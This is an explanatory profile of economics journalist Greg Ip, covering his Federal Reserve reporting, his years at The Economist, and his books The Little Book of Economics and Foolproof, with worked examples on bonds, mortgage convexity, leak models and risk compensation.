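# Greg Ip: career, books and economic commentary

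## How did Greg Ip become a Federal Reserve reporter whom markets followed?

Greg Ip is a Canadian-born economics journalist and the chief economics commentator of the Wall Street Journal, where he writes a weekly column, Capital Account. He also wrote *The Little Book of Economics* (2010) and *Foolproof* (2015), both for general readers. Before becoming a columnist, he covered the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, for the Journal from 2001 to 2008, and investors read his stories for hints about interest rates.

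Most of the early dates in this outline come from The Conference Board's *Greg Ip*, a speaker's biography from a business research group.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| May–December 1989 | Reporter, Vancouver Sun |
| From January 1990 | Economics and financial reporter, Financial Post, Toronto; later its Washington correspondent |
| From September 1995 | Business and economics reporter, Globe and Mail, Toronto |
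| 1996–2000 | Financial markets reporter, Wall Street Journal, New York |
| 2001–2008 | Fed and economy reporter, Wall Street Journal, Washington |
| 2008–2015 | US economics editor, The Economist |
| Since January 2015 | Chief economics commentator, Wall Street Journal |

### What the Fed does, and why a hint moves bonds

The Fed supervises many banks and sets a target for the federal funds rate, which banks charge one another for overnight loans. Its officials raise the rate to slow the economy and fight inflation (CNN/Money, 2003), and cut it to make borrowing cheaper and speed up growth. The Federal Open Market Committee makes these decisions. When every seat is filled, seven governors from Washington and the twelve presidents of the regional Reserve Banks take part, and twelve of the nineteen vote at any one meeting. The committee normally meets eight times a year, and between meetings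 investors try to predict what it will do.

The guesses matter because a bond's payments are fixed. A ten-year bond that pays $4 a year and returns $100 at the end is worth $100 while new ten-year bonds also pay 4 percent. If investors come to believe that the Fed will keep rates low for years, and new bonds pay only 3 percent, the old bond pays more than new ones and its price rises to about $108.50. If new bonds pay 5 percent instead, its price falls to about $92.30. A change in expectations can move the price before the Fed does anything. One newspaper story will rarely shift ten-year rates by a full percentage point, but a shift of a tenth of a point changes the price of this bond by about 80 cents per $100, or about $8 million for a fund that holds $1 billion of them.

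### Canada, and a pitch about mortgages

Ip earned a degree in journalism and economics in 1989, according to *Gregory Ip*, an alumni page from Carleton University in Ottawa. When the Journal rehired him in 2014, its staff announcement, which Talking Biz News reprinted, described the double major as portfolio diversification, because he could try one field if the other had no jobs. He told Michelle Hennessy (2024), who profiled him for the university, that his teachers had drilled microeconomics, macroeconomics, international economics and statistics into him. He was also an editor at The Charlatan, the student newspaper. In the same profile, he advises young reporters to ask a lot of questions and not to fear looking stupid.

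Ip began on the metro desk of the Vancouver Sun, then moved to business news to escape the night shift and found that he liked it. The Financial Post hired him within months and later sent him to Washington, years before the Journal posted him there. He also worked briefly at the Globe and Mail. In 1996 he offered the Journal's Money and Investing section an article about the negative convexity of mortgages. According to the announcement, the section's editor did not understand the pitch but gave him a job.

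The term describes a drawback of American mortgages for investors. Homeowners can usually repay their loans early, and many do so when rates fall, replacing them with cheaper ones. A mortgage bond passes homeowners' payments through to investors, so this refinancing returns investors' money when they can only reinvest it at a lower rate.

A simplified mortgage bond, like the ten-year bond above, pays $4 a year on $100 and lasts ten years if nobody repays early. If rates fall to 3 percent and every homeowner refinances within a year, the investor receives $104 twelve months from now, which is worth about $101 today. If rates rise to 5 percent, nobody refinances and the bond runs its full ten years.

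| Market rate | Ordinary bond | Mortgage bond |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | $108.50 | $101.00 |
| 4 percent | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| 5 percent | $92.30 | $92.30 |

The ordinary bond gains a little more when rates fall than it loses when they rise. On a graph of price against interest rates, its line curves in the holder's favor, which traders call positive convexity. The mortgage bond gains $1 when rates fall and loses $7.70 when they rise, so its line curves against the holder. Real mortgages are less extreme because some homeowners never refinance. Investors demand a higher yield for taking the risk.

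When interest rates rise, mortgage investors can expect their bonds to last longer than they had planned. Many sell government bonds to compensate, which pushes rates up further. A remark by a Fed official can start this process, so a reporter who could explain it in 1996 already understood part of how the central bank's words affect the bond market.

Ip spent his first four years at the Journal covering the bull market of the late 1990s and its scares. He was on the team that won a 1998 award from the Society of American Business Editors and Writers for coverage of the market drop of October 27, 1997, and on another that won the Overseas Press Club's Malcolm Forbes Award for reporting on the Asian financial crisis. He then asked to move to Washington, telling colleagues he wanted to "stop writing about the monkey," meaning the stock market, "and start writing about the organ grinder."

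### September 2001

Ip was in his first year on the beat when hijackers destroyed the World Trade Center. The next morning, the Journal published "Attacks Raise Fears of a Recession," which he wrote with John D. McKinnon. The article, which the Pulitzer Prizes reproduce, opens with the warning that the attacks could push a fragile world economy into recession by wrecking consumer confidence and disrupting air travel and financial markets. Sung Won Sohn, chief economist at Wells Fargo, called a full-blown global recession "highly likely."

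The reporters spent much of the article looking for a precedent. Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist, could not think of one. The nearest was the Gulf crisis of 1990, when oil prices spiked, confidence fell and a recession followed. The reporters wrote that this time might be worse because the deaths were on American soil, the whole air-travel system had shut down, and business investment and exports were already falling. But they also cited Edward Leamer of the University of California at Los Angeles, who said that disasters rarely have extreme economic consequences and that the 1994 Northridge earthquake hardly showed in the data.

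The piece's attention to the official response marks it as the work of a Fed reporter. The Fed had announced shortly after noon that its system was "open and operating" and ready to supply cash. William McDonough, president of the New York Fed, spoke by telephone from Basel, where he had been meeting other central bankers. Fed chairman Alan Greenspan had left the same meetings to fly home, but his plane had turned back to Switzerland. Ip and McKinnon concluded that the attacks almost guaranteed deeper interest-rate cuts around the world, and that the argument in Washington over protecting budget surpluses was finished.

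The prediction about interest rates was right, as the Fed cut by half a point on September 17, the day the stock market reopened. But the National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American business cycles, later dated the recession from March to November 2001. The economy was already shrinking when the article appeared and began to recover two months later, so Leamer's view held up better than Sohn's.

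The article was one of ten in the Journal's winning entry for the 2002 Pulitzer Prize for breaking news, according to Nieman Storyboard's *The Eye of the Storm* (2006). Some biographies of Ip wrongly give the year as 2003. The prize went to the newspaper's staff, who were cited for work done "under the most difficult circumstances." Those circumstances were mostly in New York, where the staff had to flee their headquarters across from the towers, according to the American Journalism Review, but Ip and McKinnon's article has a Washington dateline. The same coverage won the staff the Jesse Laventhol Prize for deadline reporting from the American Society of Newspaper Editors.

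### How the beat worked

Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor, described Ip's method while complaining about it at a meeting of the Fed's rate-setting committee in October 2007. He opened the meeting by raising a Journal article about the Fed's plans for communicating with the public. Bernanke did not think anybody had leaked the story; he said Ip had gone round the officials one at a time, got "a little of the story" from each and assembled the article from the pieces. But he thought it was bad for the institution when its internal deliberations came out, and he asked everyone to be especially careful. His remarks are in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on October 30–31, 2007*, a transcript that became public about five years later.

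That is ordinary reporting, applied to a small group of officials who all know the same secret. Each can reveal only part of it and feel that he has said very little, but the finished article may still contain something that none of them would have disclosed alone.

When Ip resigned in June 2008, Robert MacMillan of Reuters wrote that market participants "widely followed" his stories for clues to the Fed's thinking, as quoted in Talking Biz News' *WSJ's Ip leaving to join The Economist* (2008). A memo naming his successor, Jon Hilsenrath, in Talking Biz News' *WSJ names new chief economics correspondent* (2008), lists the job's duties as covering the Fed and major developments in the American and world economies, and contributing to Real Time Economics, the Journal's economics blog. Ip had created the blog, where Fed news could appear between editions of the paper.

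An episode from June 2003 shows how much weight a Journal story could carry. The federal funds rate stood at 1.25 percent, and officials had voiced concern for weeks about deflation, a general fall in prices. Investors expected a cut. John McClenahen, in *Expectations Rise For 50 Basis Point Rate Cut*, quoted a Merrill Lynch economist who agreed with the two-in-three chance of a half-point cut implied by futures prices. The week before the meeting, the Journal reported that the Fed was worried about the repercussions of lowering the rate that far. According to CNN/Money, which did not name the reporter, some economists suspected a deliberate leak meant to lower expectations.

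If it was a signal, it only partly worked, because on the eve of the decision a slim majority of the banks that deal directly with the Fed still expected a half-point cut. On June 25 the Federal Reserve (2003) announced a quarter-point cut, to 1 percent. Reuters' *US Federal Reserve trims rates to 1958 lows* (2003) reported that bond prices tumbled. A commentator at CNN/Money (2003) assumed that the Fed had been talking through the Journal, and mocked it for telling the paper that its earlier hints about buying long-term government bonds were not to be believed.

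Ip reported criticism of the Fed, which suggests he was not merely its mouthpiece. In a July 2003 story quoted in Investment Executive's *Greenspan has opportunity to clarify Fed's message*, he wrote that many critics thought the Fed had fumbled its message in June. He added that stock investors had heard the optimistic half of the Fed's statement, while bond investors were disappointed.

### The case against signalling through reporters

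Suspicion of the Journal's Fed coverage predates Ip's time on the beat. The Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability* recounts how, in the early 1990s, the Fed's policy committee waited six weeks to publish its decisions, and accurate accounts of them kept appearing on the Journal's front page. Congress objected. From February 1994, the Fed announced changes in its rate target immediately. By the time Ip arrived, a reporter could no longer reveal a decision weeks early, but a good forecast of the next one was still valuable.

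The most developed criticism comes from the economist Annette Vissing-Jorgensen, in *Central Banking with Many Voices* (2019). She searched the committee's records from 1948 to 2013 and found 114 documents in which officials discussed leaks. These include records of the June 2003 meeting, where officials discussed Washington Post and Journal articles that had moved market expectations, and the October 2007 meeting, where Bernanke named Ip. She labels the October 2007 case a "possible leak," which is harsher than Bernanke's own account supports.

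She argues that officials dislike surprising investors, because a central bank that departs from its own hints looks erratic. In her model, once an official has talked to a reporter, the committee sets a rate between the one its members prefer and the one markets now expect. Suppose the members prefer 4 percent on average, a news story has persuaded investors to expect 4.5, and the committee gives the two equal weight. It will choose 4.25, so an official who wanted higher rates has gained a quarter of a point by talking to the reporter.

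But an official who wants lower rates can do the same. When the two sides disagree strongly enough, and each has enough confidential material to choose from, both leak. Their slants cancel out, investors learn roughly the truth, and neither side gains. The committee still loses some of its freedom to respond to news that arrives before the meeting. Both sides would have been better off keeping quiet, but each does worse if it alone stays quiet, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Vissing-Jorgensen adds two harms that her model leaves out. Leaks damage the Fed's reputation, and people stop speaking freely in meetings for fear of reading their words in the paper.

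The model explains why officials might want to use a reporter, but it cannot show that any particular story by Ip was planted. A reporter who draws on many conversations is also harder to use than one who relies on a single source, because he hears from both camps. Newspaper stories are also fairer than some of the worst cases in the Fed's records, in which advisory firms sold what they learned to paying clients, because all of a newspaper's readers get the story at the same time. Bernanke's objection that private deliberations had become public still applies.

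The suspicion that the Fed leaks signals to the Journal's Fed reporter is as much about the job as about the person who holds it. ForexLive's *Soooooo Bernanke was out to lunch in 2007* (2013) called Ip the Hilsenrath of his time and added that talk of such leaks had always been conjecture. Nick Timiraos, who covers the Fed for the paper now, has the same reputation, and investingLive (2024) repeated his nickname, "Nickileaks."

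### Greenspan's record

A reporter who depends on access may go easy on the people who grant it. For most of these years Ip covered Greenspan, who ran the Fed for 18 years and retired in early 2006. In March 2005, when Greenspan still had almost a year left as chairman, Ip won the World Leadership Forum's Business Journalist of the Year award for best economics story with a two-part series on Greenspan's legacy.

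In June 2007, the Journal published a tougher examination, "Did Greenspan Add to Subprime Woes?" Ip was then on the beat and very probably wrote the story, though the long extract in Naked Capitalism (2007), a finance blog, carries no byline. It concerned subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with weak credit, which were by then defaulting in large numbers. Edward Gramlich, a Fed governor from 1997 to 2005, disclosed that in or around 2000 he had proposed sending Fed examiners into consumer-finance lenders owned by the parent companies of banks. He raised the idea privately with Greenspan and did not put it to the other governors. Gramlich said he had not pressed the matter because Greenspan "was opposed to it."

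Greenspan, also interviewed, did not recall the conversation but confirmed that he had opposed the idea. He argued that there were a great many small lenders, some of them barely scrupulous and hard to catch. Auditing them, he said, would have taken a huge effort, might have found little, and could have reduced credit to subprime borrowers. He also feared that lenders would advertise themselves as Fed-inspected and give customers a false sense of security.

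According to the article, companies with no federal supervision made 52 percent of subprime mortgages in 2005, banks and thrifts made 23 percent, and finance companies affiliated with them made 25 percent. Gramlich's examiners could have reached only the affiliated companies, as he conceded. But Greenspan's point about the many small firms does not fit the proposal well, because it was aimed at subsidiaries of bank holding companies, which in 2006 included three of the eight largest subprime lenders. Naked Capitalism found Greenspan's argument about resources dubious and suggested a cheaper alternative, in which lenders would report summary data and the Fed would audit a random sample.

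Gramlich died that September. The economist Dean Baker wrote afterward that acting on Gramlich's warnings could have spared moderate-income homebuyers much of the pain. But Baker disputed the idea that Gramlich had seen the danger before anyone else. In his view, other people had recognized it but had less access to the major newspapers.

Ip and several colleagues won the Scripps Howard Foundation's William Brewster Styles Award in 2008 for their coverage of the mortgage and housing crisis. By then he was leaving for The Economist. The editor who rehired him six years later teased him for having declared the financial crisis over and decided to move on in July 2008, after the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns but before Lehman Brothers failed in September.

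## What did he do at The Economist, and what does The Little Book of Economics teach?

Ip left the Journal for The Economist in the summer of 2008 because he wanted to use more of his own judgment in his writing, though the move meant giving up his byline. In an emailed statement to Reuters, which Talking Biz News reprinted, he called the new job a chance "to learn a more analytical and critical style of writing." He would still cover the American economy and economic policy, including the Fed.

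The move puzzled the finance blogger Felix Salmon, because Ip's name was a brand and The Economist rarely names its writers. In Salmon's *Greg Ip on the WSJ, the Economist, and Blogging*, Ip replied that the Journal had always encouraged reporters to apply their own analysis. But he thought The Economist, which its staff sometimes call a "Viewspaper," suited critical judgment particularly well, as long as it rested on facts, rigorous analysis and, where possible, economic principles. He added that "the people I most want to reach almost all read The Economist."

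He was also leaving Real Time Economics, the blog he had started, which many other people were producing by then. He would contribute instead to Free Exchange, The Economist's economics blog, which was unsigned so that readers would engage with the publication rather than individual writers. Salmon noticed that Ip had also chosen anonymity for Real Time Economics, the Journal's only anonymous blog. The Journal later joked that Ip had left because the financial crisis was over, a reason he had not given.

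### Seven years mostly without a byline

As US economics editor, Ip covered politics, economic theory, the Fed, taxes and public spending, according to the Journal's 2014 announcement in Talking Biz News. He wrote editorials, blog posts and book reviews as well as regular articles. Traders had known which Fed stories were his at the Journal, but The Economist rarely uses bylines, so outsiders cannot reliably identify most of his work there.

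The Economist does name the writers of some pieces, including its special reports, which are long surveys of a single subject. It credited Ip with one in October 2013. In *The gated globe*, Ip (2013) argued that globalization had paused since the financial crisis and that governments were choosing more carefully what to let across their borders. World exports had risen steadily as a share of output from 1986 to 2008 and then stalled, and foreign investment had followed a similar course.

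At the first G20 summit in 2008, leaders promised not to repeat the protectionism of the 1930s. Ip thought they had mostly avoided conventional import barriers but had hidden protection inside industrial policy and export promotion. India required local content in the computer, communications and solar equipment its government bought, and Brazil made the oil company Petrobras buy more from domestic suppliers. The United States and Europe subsidized green energy at home while imposing, or trying to impose, tariffs on Chinese solar panels.

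Ip saw the appeal of these gates. Open borders had helped the crisis spread, and easy foreign loans had let some countries in southern Europe run ever larger deficits. China, India, Brazil and Russia had come through better and credited their state-led capitalism. Some limits on capital flows might make sense, but officials then have to decide which investments and industries to let through, and Ip thought they often chose badly. In China, state-directed lending had diverted credit from private firms and fed a property bubble. Before the crisis, openness had steered capital to its best uses, lowered prices for consumers and increased competition, so interfering with it would slow growth.

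He was right about the direction of policy and, if anything, underestimated how far governments would go. The United States imposed conventional tariffs in 2018 and 2025, which governments had mostly avoided until then.

### The odds of three crises at once

The Dish's *How To Think About Economic Risk* (2012) relayed three probabilities that Salmon picked up from Ip that year. Ip gave a 20 percent chance to a hard landing in China, meaning an abrupt slump in growth, 40 percent to the euro falling apart, and 30 percent to the fiscal cliff, a set of American tax increases and spending cuts due at the start of 2013. Salmon thought each risk was bearable alone and asked how they might combine.

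If the three crises are independent, Ip's figures give a 33.6 percent chance of avoiding all of them (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7) and a 2.4 percent chance of suffering all of them (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3). The chance of at least one is therefore about two in three, even though Ip considered each crisis less likely than not. Salmon labeled the possible outcomes Good, Bad, Dreadful and Apocalypse, for none, one, two or three crises.

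Salmon called independence a reasonable assumption, but it is open to doubt because a collapse of the euro would have hurt China's exports. The last column below keeps Ip's three figures and assumes the strongest link between the crises that is consistent with them. Under that assumption, China crashes only if the United States goes over the cliff, which happens only if the euro breaks up.

| Crises | Independent | Tightly linked |
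|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6% | 60% |
| One | 45.2% | 10% |
| Two | 18.8% | 10% |
| Three | 2.4% | 20% |

The links make a quiet year more likely, but they also make the Apocalypse about eight times as likely. The true odds were presumably somewhere between the columns. In the end, the euro survived, Congress averted most of the fiscal cliff at the last minute, and China slowed gradually. That does not prove Ip's odds wrong, since they implied a one-in-three chance of this outcome even without the links.

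### A guide to the whole economy

Wiley published *The Little Book of Economics* in September 2010 as part of a series mostly about investing, and released a revised edition in January 2013. Mohamed El-Erian, then chief executive of the bond manager PIMCO, wrote the foreword, in which he recalled that Ip's Journal articles had started discussions in the firm's investment committee. Ip said in his introduction that he had written the book "for the citizen and investor on Main Street," not for economists with doctorates.

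Economics had a poor reputation at the time. The Economist had shown a melting textbook on its cover in 2009, and Paul Krugman, a Nobel prize winner, had called most of the previous 30 years of macroeconomics useless at best. Ip had a more practical complaint, which was that textbooks dwelt on the money supply, while he found that central banks ignored it. He had also learned about fiscal policy but not about debt crises. He told The Fiscal Times' *Beyond Guns and Butter* that he wanted to write the book he wished he had owned when he started covering economics.

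The book starts with long-run growth and moves on to recessions, forecasting, jobs and inflation. Trade and global finance come next, then presidents and their advisers, the Fed, the federal budget and government debt. The last chapters cover banks, markets and financial crises. The contents list in *The Little Book of Economics* shows that Ip added a chapter on exchange rates and the euro for the 2013 edition and merged the last two chapters. Nearly all of the book is about macroeconomics, the study of the economy as a whole. No chapter explains how a single market works, such as the market for coffee or apartments.

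The first chapter, *The Secrets of Success*, opens with a quiz about which of two countries had the brighter future in 1990. Japan had fast growth, budget surpluses and dominant manufacturers, while the United States was close to recession and full of indebted companies. Most experts would have wrongly picked Japan. Ip explains the reversal by population, capital and ideas, which determine how much an economy can produce.

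He turns this into a sum, which GuruFocus' *Easy Economics* (2018) reproduces in a digest of the chapter. If the workforce grows by 1 percent a year and productivity, or output per worker, by 1.5 percent, the economy's potential growth is 2.5 percent. A customer reviewer on the shopping site Desertcart's page for *The Little Book of Economics* calls this the book's only calculation and says it is wrong. The reviewer's arithmetic is strictly correct, because 1.01 × 1.015 is 1.02515, or growth of 2.515 percent. The difference arises because the added workers also become more productive. Economists routinely ignore it when growth rates are small, but it would matter at rates of 10 and 15 percent, where adding gives 25 percent and the true answer is 26.5 percent.

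The same reviewer's better objection is that workers and productivity affect each other. If a country adds workers without adding machines, each worker may produce less, which the sum does not explain. But Ip also asks what raises productivity. He points out that a farmer's second tractor helps less than the first, while others can copy a good idea endlessly at no cost.

In the chapter on presidents, Ip also cautions readers against crediting the obvious cause. He traces the inflation under Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter to mistakes by Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon. The deregulation people associate with Ronald Reagan began under Carter, and the internet boom of Bill Clinton's last years grew out of military research from the 1950s and 1960s.

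### From a Fed decision to jobs and prices

Ip explains interest rates with a metaphor from William McChesney Martin, a former Fed chairman, who said the Fed's role was to take away the punch bowl just when the party gets going. The Fed raises rates when people are spending too freely. Ip adds that when spending is weak, the Fed must supply enough punch to get people to come to the party at all.

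His example in the revised edition of *The Little Book of Economics* (Ip, 2013) is December 16, 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis. News came that morning that housing construction had hit a record low and consumer prices were close to falling. In the afternoon the Fed lowered its main rate from 1 percent to almost zero. It also said the rate would stay low for a while and that it would buy mortgage bonds. Stocks shot up, while bond yields and the dollar fell sharply.

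In normal times, a rate cut works first through borrowing costs. When the overnight rate falls by one percentage point, banks usually lower the prime rate, a benchmark for many business and credit card loans, by the same amount. A company with a $1 million loan tied to the prime rate then saves $10,000 a year. Mortgage rates depend more on what investors expect over many years, so they may fall by less or move before the Fed acts. If the rate on a $200,000, 30-year mortgage drops from 6 percent to 5 percent, the monthly payment falls from about $1,199 to $1,074.

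Some people who could not afford the old payment can afford the new one, so builders start more houses and hire more carpenters. The carpenters spend their wages in shops and restaurants, which may then need more staff. Rising share prices make households feel richer, and a cheaper dollar makes American goods cheaper abroad, so both add to spending.

Whether prices rise depends on how many workers and machines are idle. In a deep recession, companies can meet new orders by rehiring people and restarting equipment, with little need to charge more. As unemployment falls, employers have to offer higher wages to find staff, and customers who are earning more will put up with higher prices. The Fed then raises rates, which reverses the process. This can take a year or more, so officials have to act on forecasts.

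After December 2008 the Fed had almost no room left to cut short-term interest rates. It turned to quantitative easing, in which it creates money and buys bonds, pushing their prices up and long-term interest rates down. Ip wrote that in theory the Fed could buy every American bond, but in practice this was "the Star Trek of central banking." He told The Fiscal Times in October 2010 that the biggest risk of a second round was that it would not work. The first had brought mortgage rates to what he believed were record lows, but many would-be buyers could not qualify for a loan at any rate.

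Ip also made some forecasts in that interview. He correctly expected the Fed to announce a second round the following week, but doubted that it would name a total, and it named $600 billion. He predicted growth of more than 3 percent in 2011 and thought that forecasters who expected about 2.5 percent were too gloomy. The economy grew by about 1.6 percent. He did better on unemployment, which he expected to fall to 9 percent or perhaps lower. It ended 2011 at 8.5 percent. He had admitted that his optimism was "as much an act of faith" as a product of analysis.

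### What reviewers made of it

Most reviewers thought the book suited newcomers to economics. In a 2010 post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen recommended it to people who wanted to start reading The Economist but lacked the background. Beth Belton of USA Today praised its "understandable but not overly simplistic language." Trent Hamm, writing for the Christian Science Monitor, thought it spoke very well to newcomers, "but not so much to someone who studied it in college." The praise page of the revised edition quotes Hamm calling it the best book for anyone who has never read about economics, but leaves out that reservation.

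In his MoneyWeek review, *The Little Book of Economics By Greg Ip*, Matthew Partridge found the book handy for beginners but one-sided in places. He wrote that the chapters on the Fed's response to the crisis were so favorable that readers would wonder how anyone could criticize central banks. The only remark he found even faintly critical was that the Fed's interventions had awakened politicians to its power. Ip did know the case against the Fed, and told The Fiscal Times that history might judge Bernanke harshly for his role in allowing the crisis to develop.

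Another customer on Desertcart complained that the book was one-sided, this time about taxes. In the passage the customer quotes, Ip argues that tax cuts don't pay for themselves, because revenue fell after Reagan's and George W. Bush's cuts and rose after Clinton's increases. The customer replies that income tax revenue rose after the tax laws of 1986 and 2003. Neither argument settles the matter, because inflation and economic recovery raise revenue whatever Congress does. It is more useful to compare revenue after a cut with what the government would have collected without it. The 1986 law is also a poor test, because Congress closed tax breaks to pay for the lower rates.

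Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Book review* (2025) covers the 2013 edition of *The Little Book of Economics*. The reviewer, an economics teacher who reads popular books for classroom material, enjoyed it but expected to use little of it in class because they do not teach macroeconomics. The review quotes Ip's comparison of forecasting with flying a plane that has "erratic and imprecise instruments, a filthy windshield, and outdated, faded maps." It describes the book as out of print, very focused on the United States and quite dated, but still sound on the core ideas.

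Parts of the book are dated in minor ways. Ip wrote that China's population should start to decline in 2026, but by official figures the decline began in 2022. The larger gap is the inflation of 2021 to 2023. Ip wrote both editions when the Fed's problem was weak spending, and the jacket of the first advertised an explanation of why deflation is even worse than inflation. In the year to June 2022, American consumer prices rose by 9.1 percent. The Fed raised its rate from near zero to above 5 percent in less than 18 months, and many economists predicted a recession. But inflation fell to about 3 percent by mid-2023 while unemployment stayed below 4 percent. Higher rates probably helped, but so did the recovery of factories and shipping from the pandemic and a fall in energy prices after the shock of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The punch bowl metaphor explains how the Fed influences spending,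 but much of this inflation came from supply shortages.

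## What does Foolproof argue, and does the argument hold?

In *Foolproof: Why Safety Can Be Dangerous and How Danger Makes Us Safe*, which Little, Brown published in October 2015, Ip traces financial crises back to the calm years before them. He looks for the same pattern in forests, football, rivers and aircraft.

Ip argues that when a safety measure reduces a known danger, people feel safer and take more risk, or the danger moves somewhere nobody is watching. In his account, nothing goes wrong for a long time, but when the protection finally fails, the loss is larger than the ones it had prevented. A column in Jewish World Review adds that the feeling of security is usually well founded, because the measure does work.

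Economists call the extra risk-taking "risk compensation", but it is only one of the mechanisms in the book. In slides for a talk in Washington that month, Ip added that removing one danger can let another build up unnoticed, and that people who protect themselves can endanger everyone else. Antibiotics, for example, help the patient but also help resistant bacteria spread. Each mechanism needs its own evidence. A study of drivers provides little evidence about wildfires, because brush piles up in a forest whether or not anyone feels safe.

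### Minsky and the crisis of 2008

According to David Lynch's review *The Margin of Safety* (strategy+business, 2016), Ip took the financial version of his argument from the American economist Hyman Minsky, whose main insight Ip summarizes as "stability is destabilizing." Minsky thought lending became riskier in good times. At first, most borrowers can pay the interest and principal out of their income. After some quiet years, lenders accept borrowers who can cover only the interest and must keep taking out new loans to repay old ones. Eventually they lend to people who can repay only if the asset they bought keeps rising in price. By then, a fall in prices that borrowers could once have survived will ruin many of them.

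Ip applied this to the Great Moderation, the period of steady growth and mild recessions in rich economies from the mid-1980s to 2007. Central bankers had beaten the inflation of the 1970s and contained several market panics, and recessions came about once a decade instead of every few years. Investors grew complacent and took on more debt. By 2008, Ip wrote, the world economy was like a forest that "hadn't burned in decades," as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Down With Safety* (2016).

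Tighter bank rules also moved risk elsewhere. Arnold Kling, an economist who reviewed the book for Econlib, quotes Ip's account of how higher capital requirements made traditional lending more expensive. Other firms and the capital markets took over much of the riskier business, later called shadow banking. Regulators welcomed the change because earlier crises had always involved banks.

Firms also protected themselves at one another's expense. As mortgage securities lost value, Goldman Sachs and other clients of the insurer AIG demanded more collateral from it. Each demand was prudent, but together they brought AIG down before it owed any payout on the securities.

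Ip asked Paul Volcker, the Fed chairman who had brought down the inflation of the 1970s, whether he and his successors had encouraged risk-taking by seeming ready to rescue the economy. Volcker would not accept full responsibility. When Ip then suggested partial responsibility, Volcker laughed and said no, according to the exchange quoted in The Sunday Guardian's *Managing risk in the world of money-minded fools*.

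The timing fits Ip's theory, but calm cannot be the whole explanation, because Canada and Australia also had long expansions and low inflation without a banking collapse in 2008. American lenders earned fees on bad mortgages and then sold them to investors, and Greenspan had opposed closer inspection of some subprime lenders. Ip's theory is better at explaining why so many people accepted these risks than why some countries avoided a collapse.

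### Helmets, levees and fires

Football helmets are one of Ip's clearest cases of risk compensation. Players who wore them began to use their heads as battering rams. In Reason's *When Safety Measures Make Us Unsafe*, the sociologist Harvey Molotch writes that head injuries fell, but permanent quadriplegia rose threefold and broken necks fourfold. College football then kept the helmets but banned spearing, or deliberately ramming an opponent with the head, and spinal injuries "fell dramatically."

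Levees are harder to judge because they keep out ordinary floods, but people then build behind them, and a flood that breaks through does far more damage. The geographer Gilbert White warned about this in the 1940s, and researchers now call it the levee effect. American insurance rules can add to it, because owners behind a levee that meets the federal standard generally do not have to buy flood insurance. A levee can also send more water to towns downstream.

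Suppose a town has $100 million of property and a 4 percent chance each year of a flood that destroys it all. Its average loss is $4 million a year. A levee cuts the chance to 1 percent and the average loss to $1 million. If the town then grows until it has $400 million of property, the average loss returns to $4 million, and a flood destroys four times as much property as before. But the larger disaster does not prove that the levee was a mistake, because the town has the use of the additional $300 million of property until the flood comes.

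Construction on a floodplain also doesn't prove that a levee caused it. RFF's *‘Foolproof,’ by Greg Ip* (2015), a notice from Carolyn Kousky's research institute, confirms that Ip draws at length on her flood research. But Ip's slides show a steep rise in the value of buildings in New York's flood zone, which had no major levee or surge barrier. People build by the water because they want to live and work there. To measure a levee's effect, researchers have to compare protected land with similar unprotected land.

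Suppressing forest fires can make later fires worse even if nobody changes their behavior. After fires in 1910 burned 5,000 square miles of the American West and killed 85 people, the Forest Service committed itself to suppression. It later aimed to control every fire by 10 a.m. on the day after its discovery. Brush and young trees that small fires would have cleared built up as fuel, and the young trees let flames climb to the crowns of the old ones. Suppression is only part of the cause, because a hotter climate has also made the fires worse.

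Ip's main example is a fire that the National Park Service lit near Los Alamos, New Mexico, in May 2000 to burn off accumulated brush. It escaped into the town. The table compares the figures in Lynch's review of the book with those in *Lessons Learned From the Cerro Grande (Los Alamos) Fire* (Hill, 2000), which is testimony from Congress's auditors.

| | Lynch's review | Official testimony |
|---|---|---|
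| Planned burn | 900 acres | Up to 900 acres |
| Area burned | 48,000 acres | Almost 48,000 acres |
| Homes | 200 destroyed | About 280 destroyed or damaged |
| Firefighters | 1,400 | Over 1,000 |

The figures agree except on the number of homes destroyed. The Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *Cerro Grande Escaped Prescribed Fire 2000* gives 235 structures, while Claims Journal's *Northern N.M. Communities Remember Cerro Grande Fire 5 Years Later* (2005) reports more than 400 homes. The larger number probably counts households, since some buildings housed several families and the fire displaced more than 400 families.

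The testimony also complicates the lesson. The crew lit the fire at the start of the wildfire season, during a three-year drought, after four other planned burns in the region had escaped within two weeks. Backup crews took seven to nine hours to arrive because two agencies disagreed about when they could be sent. Decades of suppression had let the fuel build up, but the immediate cause was a badly planned attempt to remove it. Most planned burns go well, but another escaped in 2022 and became part of the largest wildfire in New Mexico's history, which burned more than 341,000 acres.

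### Seat belts and brakes

Cars provide the best test of risk compensation, because governments count crashes and introduce safety rules on known dates. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety features that Washington had made compulsory in the 1960s, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. He concluded that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate," as quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). Fewer car occupants died, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did. He argued that safer cars had made risky driving less dangerous for drivers, so people did more of it.

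Suppose that 100 people a year die on a country's roads and a new device cuts the risk per mile by 20 percent. If people drive as much as before, 80 die. If they drive 25 percent more, the toll returns to 100 (80 × 1.25). If they drive 10 percent more, 88 die, so the device still saves 12 lives a year instead of 20. A device that cut the risk by half would save lives unless people drove at least twice as much. Drivers are more likely to respond by speeding up or braking later than by driving more miles, but the arithmetic is similar.

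In Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn’t*, the economist David Henderson stresses that Peltzman's theory does not require riskier driving to fully offset the gains from safety measures. He adds that faster driving has some value because it saves time.

Later researchers mostly found a smaller offset than Peltzman had, or none. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the engineering gains far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.

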